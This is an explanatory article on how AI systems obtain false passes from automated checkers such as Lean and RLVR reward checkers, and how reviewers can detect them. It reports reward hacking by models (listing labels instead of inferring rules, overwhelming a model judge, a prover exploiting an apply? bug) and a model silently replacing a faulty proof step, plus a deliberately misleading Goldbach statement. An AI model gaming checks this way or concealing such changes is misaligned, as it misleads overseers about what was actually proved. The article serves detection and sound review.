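# False passes: how AI systems satisfy automated checkers without solving the problem, and how to detect it

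## What an automated checker certifies and where a false pass can enter

An automated checker is a program that decides, without a person, whether a submitted proof, program or answer is correct. A false pass is a submission that the checker accepts although it does not solve the intended problem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a blog post by the security firm Trail of Bits, presents a short piece of code that Lean, the proof-checking software most popular among mathematicians, accepted as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem took more than 350 years to prove, and the Lean proof that Anthropic had announced five days earlier runs to 13 million lines. The short code exploits a fault in how Lean cut up strings of text and uses no number theory. Lean's logical definition of the operation gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave a non-empty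 one. Accepting both results means accepting a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The Lean developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

### Where checkers decide, and why people trust them

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the checker's verdict is the reward. A model writes a batch of responses to one problem, the checker scores each with 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the responses that beat the batch average more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of this method in *Checking the Checkers*. They explain that it is appealing because the reward is inexpensive and needs no human labels, and because developers have widely assumed that it is hard to game. They also note that the algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false passes. A rising reward therefore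 means progress on the task only while the checker judges correctness reliably, a condition that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states at the start of its analysis.

Benchmarks use the same checkers to measure models instead of training them. A harness, the software around the checker, runs it on a model's submissions and counts the passes, and that count becomes the published score.

In mathematics, automated checkers have begun to stand in for referees. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions a mathematician who held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. When OpenAI posted 722 AI-written papers in October 2026, around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026); the three papers that OpenAI then withdrew over a sign error had none. The volume of formal proofs also encourages this shift. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians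 should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. Anthropic produced 13 million lines on Fermat in 11 days, which is more than anyone will referee by eye.

The alternative to a fixed procedure is a person's judgement or a model's, and model judges are easy to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which a language model acting as judge produced 33.6% false positives, while a rule-based checker produced none but had 10.4% false negatives. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent rewarded by such a model judge learned to embed strings of increasingly complex code in its output. This overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes until the developers added a check on style. That particular trick would not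 work on a program that applies fixed rules to each step of a proof.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) dispute that a mechanical pass is the better evidence. They renew an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a theorem earns belief when people read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and that mechanical checking does not replace this. They call OpenAI's 722 papers industrial pollution. The argument goes too far as a case against checkers, since a machine will catch the sign error that a tired reader misses. But they are right that human attention is scarce, and this makes false passes more harmful, because the more a result depends on the checker alone, the fewer people can notice that the checker was wrong.

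### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant: software in which people, or AI systems, state theorems formally and a machine checks the proofs. Rocq and Isabelle are others. Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from the examples in Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement: for any two propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds. The second line is the proof, which takes the two halves of h and combines them in the opposite order.

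Lean treats a proposition as a type, meaning a kind of object, and each proof of it as an object of that type. Checking a proof is then type checking, which many programming languages use to make sure that a function expecting a number receives one.

Before that can happen, a part of Lean called the elaborator expands what the user typed into a fully detailed object, the proof term. It turns the angle brackets above into `And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`. For longer proofs, users call tactics, small programs that search for a term and build it, instead of writing the term by hand.

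The kernel, the small core that alone decides whether a proof is valid, then checks the term. `And.right h` is a proof of q, and `And.left h` is a proof of p. `And.intro` combines them, in that order, into a proof of "q and p". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If the halves were in their original order, the term would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it.

The kernel certifies only that a given term proves a given formal statement. It doesn't check whether anybody wanted that statement or whether it matches a question originally asked in English. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) limit trust to this step and argue that everything before and after it needs some other kind of check.

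Within the boundary, the design is strong. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that the kernel can stay small because the core language is much simpler than the one users write in. A buggy tactic can at worst build a bad term, which the kernel rejects. Tactics, however complicated, can therefore be left out of the trusted base, which is all the software that must be correct for a pass to be reliable.

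Metaprograms, which are code that runs inside Lean and builds or alters terms and declarations, complicate this. Tactics are metaprograms, and so is much of the notation that makes Lean convenient for mathematicians. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post in which two formal-methods practitioners announce a bet, explains that a file can redefine what the word "theorem" does and that its code can read and write files on the machine while Lean processes it. A metaprogram can also send a declaration directly to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator's checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing kernels, still considers metaprograms harmless, though untrusted, because they have to produce a term for the kernel to check, but it limits this claim to proofs exported from Lean. The guarantee therefore covers the exported term, which may differ from what the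 source file appears to prove.

Lean also accepts some statements, called axioms, without proof. Three are standard. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, one picks an element from any non-empty type, and one supports merging related objects into one. Anyone can declare further axioms, and a theorem is only as reliable as the axioms it uses. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for any missing proof, so that an author can sketch the outline first and fill the gaps later. Lean treats each use of it as an appeal to a special axiom and prints a warning.

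According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the blue check marks appear next to a theorem even when a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom that the theorem and its dependencies use. For the short Fermat proof, the list had a fourth entry, an axiom that lets Lean accept the output of compiled code without the kernel repeating the computation. That axiom was false, and the kernel had correctly derived Fermat's Last Theorem from it.

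A system that accepts one contradiction can prove any statement. Suppose it accepts both A and not-A. From A it follows that "A or B" is true for any B, and since not-A rules out A, B must be true. Lean has this reasoning built in. Its proposition `False` has no proof, "not A" means "A implies `False`", and a rule called `False.elim` turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything. The textbook demonstrates the rule by declaring an axiom of `False` and proving 1 = 0 in one line. An accepted proof of `False` could therefore be used to prove every open conjecture and its negation.

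### Five places where a false pass can enter

Most checkers have no kernel. A program that marks final answers compares them with an answer key, and a program that marks code runs it against tests. A false pass can enter at five places across these checkers and proof assistants.

1. The statement. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, "solved" Problem 124 from the list of questions left by Paul Erdős. As Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount, the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, and the slip went unnoticed until the AI found a trivial proof.

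2. The harness. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug allowed the tactic `apply?` to report success although no finished theorem had gone through the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rested on it. The short Fermat proof belongs here too, since a harness that looked at the check marks and not at the axioms would have counted it as a solution.

3. The kernel. A soundness bug is a programming mistake that lets the kernel accept an invalid proof. Lean's developers fixed two in July 2026, one described in the release notes for Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and one behind a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, on which de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the details.

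4. The answer key or the tests. One answer checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger. Tests for code can be too few to expose a wrong program.

5. The reported score. Every individual check can be sound while the published claim exceeds what the checks covered. Of about 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who takes "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" will count 38 passes too many. An older case is *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), where a model reached the right final answer at least once in 256 tries on 84.5% of problems. After discounting answers that came from faulty reasoning, the researchers would vouch only for something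 above 68%.

### Accident, habit or search

The same false pass can have different causes. The one on Problem 124 was accidental. Aristotle validly proved the statement it was given, so the fix is to correct the statement.

A habit learned in training is harder to repair because reward has reinforced it, and the model will use it again on the next problem that allows it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes tasks in which a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with an automated checker often skip the rule and list the label of each example. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks, with a checker that checked only the labels.

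Sometimes a person asks an AI system to look for the flaw. Trail of Bits found the string fault while testing GPT-5.6 for code review, and Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find the kernel bug that Lean 4.32.1 fixes. These discoveries show that the flaws exist and that current models can help find them, but they are not evidence that a model would exploit a flaw without being asked.

The evidence is not always enough to tell the three apart. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* thinks it is unclear whether people deliberately looked for all the soundness bugs that OpenAI has reported to Lean's developers, or whether models found some of them through reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Ammanamanchi and colleagues take the `apply?` proofs as a sign that trained provers will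 exploit any loophole that raises the reward. They may well be right, but three proofs are too few to show whether the provers exploit loopholes habitually or found this one by chance.

A reviewer can judge a single pass without knowing the motive behind it. Lean's official guidance on validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts from malicious ones, meaning code written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The Lean Language Reference puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class.

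### What share of passes is false

How much a pass is worth depends on more than the quality of the checker. Take one attempt at one problem. With probability p it is an honest solution, and the checker accepts it. With probability q it is not a solution but hits a flaw, and the checker accepts it anyway. In all other cases the checker rejects it. An attempt cannot be both honest and false, so the chance of a pass is p + q, and the share of passes that are false is

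q / (p + q).

Suppose attempts hit a flaw in the checker once in ten thousand times, so q = 0.0001. On a problem that the system solves once in a thousand attempts, p is 0.001 and false passes make up 0.0001/0.0011 of all passes, about 9%. On a problem a hundred times harder, p is 0.00001 and the share is 0.0001/0.00011, about 91%. A pass is weaker evidence of a solution on the harder problem because real solutions are rarer, while attempts hit the flaw just as often.

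If the attempts are independent, the first pass is equally likely to be false however many attempts it took. Ten thousand attempts at the harder problem have about a two-in-three chance of producing some pass, but less than a one-in-ten chance of producing a genuine one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier research that found this effect in programming tasks, where the tests' false positives limit the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach and the best number of attempts is often small.

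Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the same ratio from the probability ε that a wrong attempt passes, which makes q equal to (1 − p)ε. To test the prediction, they grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the checker accepted one, then had human experts regrade a sample of the accepted responses. The share of false passes was 28% when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that regraded the responses found, at best, about half as many false passes as the experts did.

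The 2022 paper on quantitative reasoning had reported a similar pattern, with a false share below 5% on the easiest level of its benchmark and 30% on the hardest, though the share did not rise steadily in between. These measurements mostly concern right answers reached by bad reasoning, which a checker of final answers cannot detect. They support the direction of the formula but do not give a rate for proof kernels. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that collect discoveries, derives a ratio of the same form, in which even a small false-positive rate can fill the accepted set with invalid discoveries as new genuine ones become rare.

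The formula assumes that q stays constant as p falls, which is reasonable for some flaws but not others. A kernel flaw that allows a proof of `False` can be used to prove any theorem, so q need not shrink on harder problems. A misstated theorem affects only its own problem, where q can be anything from zero to nearly one. Training against a flawed checker raises q. The two quantities also vary together across models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* confirms on three programming benchmarks that a model's accuracy and its false-positive rate are correlated. For a famous conjecture, nobody is likely to know either p or q to within a factor of ten.

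Even without exact numbers, we can use the ratio to estimate how much another check would help. A second check that catches 99 of every 100 false passes and rejects no correct solutions divides q by 100. On the harder of the two problems above, that reduces the share of passes that are false from 91% to 9%.

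## Checking that the formal statement matches the question

If someone translates a question into Lean incorrectly, even a flawless kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A reviewer will notice the error only by comparing the formal statement with the original question. This is far less work than reading the proof, but it takes practice because most wrong statements look like ordinary mathematics.

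### How a translation goes wrong

A theorem has hypotheses, which are its assumptions, and a conclusion. If the translator drops part of the conclusion, the theorem becomes easier to prove. At the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants had to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then determine when equality holds. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in their audit of formal benchmarks that a widely used Lean version contains only the inequality, so a system can pass without determining when equality holds.

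Leaving out a condition on something the solver has to find also makes the theorem easier. One textbook exercise is to show that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a kind of subgroup defined for a prime p) for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version omitted the requirement that p be a prime dividing 312, so the solver can choose p = 1 and offer the subgroup containing only the identity.

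A missing hypothesis usually makes a theorem harder to prove, because the theorem then covers more cases and may be false in some of them. In an Asian Pacific olympiad problem, the task is to prove that the pairs among 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct, and 997 copies of one point have only one midpoint. That version is false, so it lowers a prover's score but cannot produce a false pass.

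Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify all such omissions as errors that make a problem easier, which is too simple. Their leading example of a missing hypothesis is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space has finite dimension. With the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, the result holds in any dimension, so the assumption is not essential, although they call it that. The Lean theorem is just more general, and a proof of it does answer the exercise.

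Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because they make a theorem vacuously true. A problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, concerns an endlessly repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator wrote "shortest" as "no number smaller than N is a period". But N is at least 3 here, and 0 is a period of every word by Lean's definition, since shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word can meet the hypothesis, so a prover can derive a contradiction in a few lines and conclude anything from it, without any combinatorics. The correct version restricts the condition to numbers strictly between 0 and N, and CombiBench has since changed the problem.

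Using the wrong number domain can cause a similar problem. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because Lean accepts definitions of false statements as well as true ones.

### Lean's arithmetic conventions

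Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. When ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, or the answer lies outside the number system in use, Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, return a default or rounded value.

| Expression | On paper | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3, natural numbers | −1 | 0 |
| 1 / 2, natural numbers | one half | 0 |
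| 2 / 0, real numbers | undefined | 0 |
| √−1, real numbers | no real value | 0 |
| least element of an empty set of natural numbers | none | 0 |

These conventions are consistent and do not make the kernel unsound. They cause trouble when a translator copies a formula from paper without thinking about types. For example, the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5. In one benchmark's version, Lean divides natural numbers and rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9. The smallest n is then 9, and the correct answer of 5 cannot be proved.

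Truncated subtraction can also make a famous open-looking problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built a misleading Lean version in which a subtraction that comes to zero replaces the equation. A statement of this kind, without its proof, could look like this:

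```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0
```

In Lean's natural numbers, (p + q) − n = 0 means only that p + q is at most n, not that the two are equal, because Lean returns 0 when a subtraction would give a negative number. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the equation for every n ≥ 6, although they are a real solution only for n = 6. For n = 20, 6 − 20 should be −14, but Lean returns 0 and the pair passes.

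Karazoupis submitted his version to a public checking service, where all six kernel checks accepted it. He then tested the pair (3, 3) with exact integer arithmetic on 999,998 even targets, and it failed on 999,997 of them. This is a small demonstration with a deliberate flaw, so it doesn't show how often such flaws occur. Anyone who knows how Lean subtracts can spot the flaw in the last clause. More kernels would not help, because they would all check the same flawed statement, and the proof of that statement is valid. Writing the condition as p + q = n removes the flaw.

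Accidental mismatches often block a correct answer instead of letting a wrong one pass. A problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems from school to undergraduate level, involves the quantity t² − 12t + 180 for t from 1 to 6, which equals 160 only at t = 2. With natural numbers, subtraction stops at 0, so t² − 12t is 0 for all six values. The quantity is then always 180, and a prover cannot prove the right answer even if it has found it.

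### How common the faults are in benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five benchmarks: FormalMath, CombiBench, miniF2F (olympiad-style problems), ProofNet (undergraduate textbook exercises) and ProverBench (released by DeepSeek). Including forks and corrected editions, the search covered 13 variants and 10,318 problems, many of them counted more than once. The automated checkers returned 4,833 findings, of which 398 have a mechanical certificate.

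The checkers are Lean metaprograms that go through each statement after the elaborator has expanded it. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b in the natural numbers, it runs Lean's automatic tactics to try to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses. A proof shows that the subtraction cannot truncate, and without one the checker issues a warning. The check for division by b works the same way, with the claim b ≠ 0. Other checkers look for definite faults. One tries small values, such as integers from −10 to 10, to find a counterexample, and another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

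A warning does not prove there is a fault. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found 13 false alarms, typically because the tactics missed a condition in a type or structure that made the expression safe. A language model's review of the warnings on that benchmark reduced them from 427 to 277 and kept every fault already known to be real. On the hand-labelled set, however, the same model dismissed 7 of the 42 real faults.

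The 398 certified findings are a count of broken problems and a poor guide to the number of possible false passes. Half of them, 199, are axioms declared in ProverBench's problem files. Such an axiom is a defect because a prover can cite it instead of proving anything, but it need not be false. The example printed in the paper, that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1, is true. Another 79 are counterexamples, and a statement with a counterexample can't be proved by honest means. Reviewers should worry most about true and provable statements that are weaker than the question, which static checkers often can't detect.

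For those, the researchers tested whether language models could detect six types of error in 92 problems with known labels. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. It did worst on errors where the translator had misread the logic of the problem. Newer models may well do better, but at these rates a reviewer can use a model to decide where to read first, not to confirm that a statement is correct.

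Correcting the statements raised some scores and lowered others. The researchers picked 20 problems with certified faults, all unprovable as written, and two provers solved none of them. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. On ProofNet, where some statements had been too weak, repairing them lowered the pass rates of the provers tested. These effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the problems are sound. Published scores are also hard to compare, because miniF2F alone has at least five versions in wide use and researchers often don't report which one they used.

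### What the Lean code attached to a paper covers

For a research result, the formal statement has to match the theorem the paper announces. Buzzard counted about 38 mismatches among the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, or roughly 13%. In one of them, the paper claims a fully general proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but it isn't the conjecture. His impression is that OpenAI published before some formalisations were finished.

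Checking that a formal statement matches the claimed result can take a lot of reading. In the autumn of 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement fits in a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no regular family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, without a proof, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

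Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the classification statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument that no definition produced the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, because the list would then be incomplete, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. But if a definition were too broad, so that an entry in the list included groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be easier to prove, so the proof is only weak evidence against that error.

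Compiling code also can't settle a disagreement about what the code means. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that one can recover certain infinite groups from an algebra built out of them. In September the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) shared the abstract of a paper calling the disproof invalid. Its author had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, reported two independent failures, and formalised both objections in Lean without errors or gaps. If both sets of code are sound, at least one doesn't mean what its author says it means. Two other sources support OpenAI's disproof. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026), a research paper from August, also presents two different groups with the same algebra, and it describes OpenAI's construction as producing infinitely many.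 Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, records the conjecture as disproved. Most likely, the objector's Lean theorems are valid but don't describe OpenAI's groups.

### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

A paper can also state the right theorem in Lean and still contain a written proof that nobody has checked. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had shown that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, because a smooth fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean formalisation that took another model, GPT-6 Astra, 17 more hours. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

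Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that the Lean check does not show that the written proof is correct. They distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the easier one, a system receives a correct formal theorem and a written proof, and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. In the harder one, it must translate every definition, lemma and argument faithfully. The easier task favours replacing a faulty step in the written proof over preserving it.

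They demonstrate this with a school-level example, the fact that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model silently switched to the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was right.

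They found two such differences in OpenAI's files. Lemma 8.6 of the written paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorems need m + 5 because they use a cruder estimate. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each point of a two-dimensional grid. The terms shrink like the inverse cube of the distance in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in Lean. Either is fast enough for the sum to be finite, so this discrepancy gives no reason to think that the paper's lemma is false. The second difference is larger. In place of the paper's bound (10.19), on an effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method, and its bound contains an extra quantity that can't simply be removed to recover the paper's version.

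People who argue about this case can easily run together three claims.

Lean has accepted a proof of the formal theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct.

The formal theorem is the one OpenAI announced. The two discrepancies found do not count against this, because both concern intermediate steps. A reader needs to check the final statement against the official problem description, in particular the external force. OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D of that description, which allow an external force. The theorem does not establish what happens to a fluid without one, though a headline that "Navier–Stokes is solved" can easily lead readers to think it does.

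Lean has not checked the written proof for at least the two bounds, so that proof needs referees like any other. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether it is correct.

So the criticism does not overturn the result, but anyone reusing Lemma 8.6 as printed cannot cite the Lean code for it. Calling the differences mistranslations seems a little harsh, since OpenAI's code repository accurately describes its contents as formalisations of the *results* in the papers, which does not require formalising the papers' proofs. But few readers will notice that distinction, and OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly to clarify it.

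OpenAI was more explicit in a later release, in December 2026, of six papers and a Lean proof on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere in the stricter sense used in calculus. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean theorem is exactly the negation of the conjecture, which a single counterexample is enough to prove. The release note says that the theorem does not cover the papers' further claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples. OpenAI also says that the Lean argument takes a different route from the lead paper. These notes let readers tell which claims have a machine-checked proof and which still depend on human referees.

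Bastounis and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that faithful translation is in general harder than any computational problem. Their argument uses definitions that may not refer to anything. Suppose a text defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. For x + y = n there is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 always works. Lean's operator for the least element then returns 0, and theorems about this nonexistent number still compile. No algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether such an n exists, so no translator can always determine whether the text makes sense. The reasoning is sound, but it applies to a translator that must handle every possible case. A reviewer with one paper can require a proof that the number exists and reject the translation without one.

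In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users who opened the files disagreed that the translations were faithful. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a user who looked for them could not find any without a fatal error.

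### How to check a statement

Reviewers need to read the final theorem and every definition it depends on, stopping at definitions that come from Mathlib. They can skip the proofs because Lean's kernel checks them. The review needs a subject specialist, who can tell whether a definition such as that of a sporadic group is correct, and an experienced Lean user, who will notice a natural number where an integer belongs, though one person may fill both roles. Preferably, neither reviewer wrote the translation, and both write down in words what the theorem should say before they open the file. Asking a model to translate the Lean back into English can help them understand the code, but that translation can be unfaithful too.

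They can then test the statement as a programmer tests code:

1. Match each part of the question with a part of the formal conclusion. This exposes a missing equality case, or a corollary standing in for the main theorem.

2. Prove a short lemma giving an example that meets all the hypotheses at once. For the CombiBench problem, anyone who had tried this with the word *abbabb…* and N = 3 would have got stuck at period 0.

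3. Substitute small and extreme values, such as 0, 1, the empty set and points that coincide. Zero is enough to refute the faulty version of Fermat. Where the theorem says that something exists, check what the proof supplies: at target 20, the misleading Goldbach theorem supplies 3 and 3.

4. For every subtraction of natural numbers, prove that the result cannot be negative, or rewrite it as an addition. For every division, prove that the divisor is not zero, and make sure that whole-number division is intended. For every "smallest" element, prove that the set is not empty.

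5. Test each new definition with a known example and a known non-example. The word *abab…* should have shortest period 2 and should not have shortest period 4. The smallest sporadic group should have 7,920 elements. Non-examples matter because they are what catches a definition that is too generous.

6. Give an automatic prover a few minutes on the statement and on its negation. If it quickly proves something that was supposed to be hard, reread the statement before celebrating. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that AI work on the Erdős problems uncovered a condition placed on the wrong variable in Problem 480, as well as a missing hypothesis in Problem 56.

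7. Switch off Lean's `autoImplicit` option while compiling the statement. With the option on, Lean can treat a mistyped or undeclared name as a new variable, and the file compiles with a different meaning.

For a published paper, the reviewer should also record which numbered theorem the Lean code proves and whether anyone has compared the formal argument with the written one.

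## Checking that the software around the kernel was not fooled

Even when the formal statement is correct, the harness can produce a false pass. Many harnesses don't check whether the kernel accepted the theorem. They run Lean on a file and count it as a solution if the output contains no error and no mention of `sorry`. But Lean can also produce such output when it stops before reaching the theorem, or when the file proves a different statement under the same name.

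It is safer to look at the environment, Lean's internal record of the definitions and theorems it has accepted. In normal use, a theorem enters the environment only after the kernel has checked it.

### The missing theorems of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) reports that the larger version proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate competition. Training also used Lean's acceptance of a proof as the main reward. The tests ran on Lean 4.9.0, a version from the previous summer.

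Lean users read the proofs and noticed within days that something was wrong. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread Andy Jiang started on the Lean community's forum, Wang Jingting pointed out that both sample proofs in the report's appendix used a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Jason Rute added that the proof he looked at ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Others searched the 439 miniF2F proofs DeepSeek published and found one more that used `apply?`.

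The tactic searches the library for lemmas that might help and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can carry on. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`. In this case it didn't, and the forum spent a day working out why. People suspected the program that passed code to Lean, then a limit of 500 messages in the editor, until Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause.

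Lean has two kinds of `sorry`. Users write the ordinary kind. Lean inserts the synthetic kind after reporting an error, so that it can process the rest of the file. It then suppresses later errors that mention a synthetic `sorry`, because the user should already know about the problem. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` inserted the synthetic kind without reporting anything first.

DeepSeek's proofs contained a second mistake. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and these proofs introduced a level that was not in the theorem's statement. Lean detected this, but the error message contained the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean suppressed it. The suppressed error still stopped the elaborator just before the step that sends the theorem to the kernel, adds it to the environment and prints the warning about `sorry`.

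So the theorem was missing, but the editor showed no errors or warnings and the build command reported success. Even lean4checker, a tool that reruns the kernel on a compiled file, found nothing wrong, because the file did not contain the theorem.

The three affected proofs were these:

- The miniF2F problem says that if n non-negative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n.
- Problem A4 of the 2005 Putnam competition concerns an n × n grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If it contains an a × b block of 1s, then ab ≤ n. The model converted both sides of the inequality into sizes of sets and back with a function called `Cardinal.toNat`, and put `apply?` in the middle. The detour is mathematically pointless, but it introduces the stray universe.
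- Problem B4 of 2007 asks for the number of pairs of polynomials that satisfy an equation. Zhu could not get the printed proof to run, because of an indentation error, but it has the same combination of `apply?` and a lemma about set sizes.

The damage to the published scores was small. The miniF2F proof belongs to the validation half of the benchmark, so the 88.9% score on the test half was unaffected. One forum user checked the axioms of every published miniF2F proof on Lean 4.9.0, and the other 438 passed. The PutnamBench results were more doubtful. Both faulty proofs there came from the 7B model, which DeepSeek had reported often used `Cardinal.toNat`. Zhu suggested rewriting the paragraph about this in DeepSeek's report, because the model had apparently discovered how to exploit a bug.

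Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the prover, explained that its harness relied on warning messages and that the new one probably did too. By May 5, DeepSeek had sent its PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas for outside verification, as he confirmed in Rute (2025), *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*. DeepSeek's technical report also acknowledges the exploit, according to Vamshi and Yang (2026), *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. A later paper on a rival prover, *Goedel-Prover-V2*, credits DeepSeek's large model with 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49. The two faulty proofs don't explain this change, because they came from the small model.

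Another change in Lean 4.13.0, which was already available when DeepSeek published, had incidentally removed this form of the fault. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current release, and Lean's developers fixed it in 4.20.0. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, classed the fault as a user-interface bug. It was not a soundness bug, because the supposed theorem never entered the environment, so no later proof could use it.

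The harness could have caught all this with one extra line that looks up the theorem by name after the file has run, for example with `#print axioms`. On Lean 4.9.0, this lookup finds no such theorem. Rob Lewis's program for grading students' homework already included this check, and it rejected a minimal version of the faulty proof. Morrison thought that anyone running an AI pipeline should take responsibility for the check. Rute replied that Lean needed an easy, robust grader, or people would not bother. In practice both are needed, because a good grader doesn't help people who read only the warnings.

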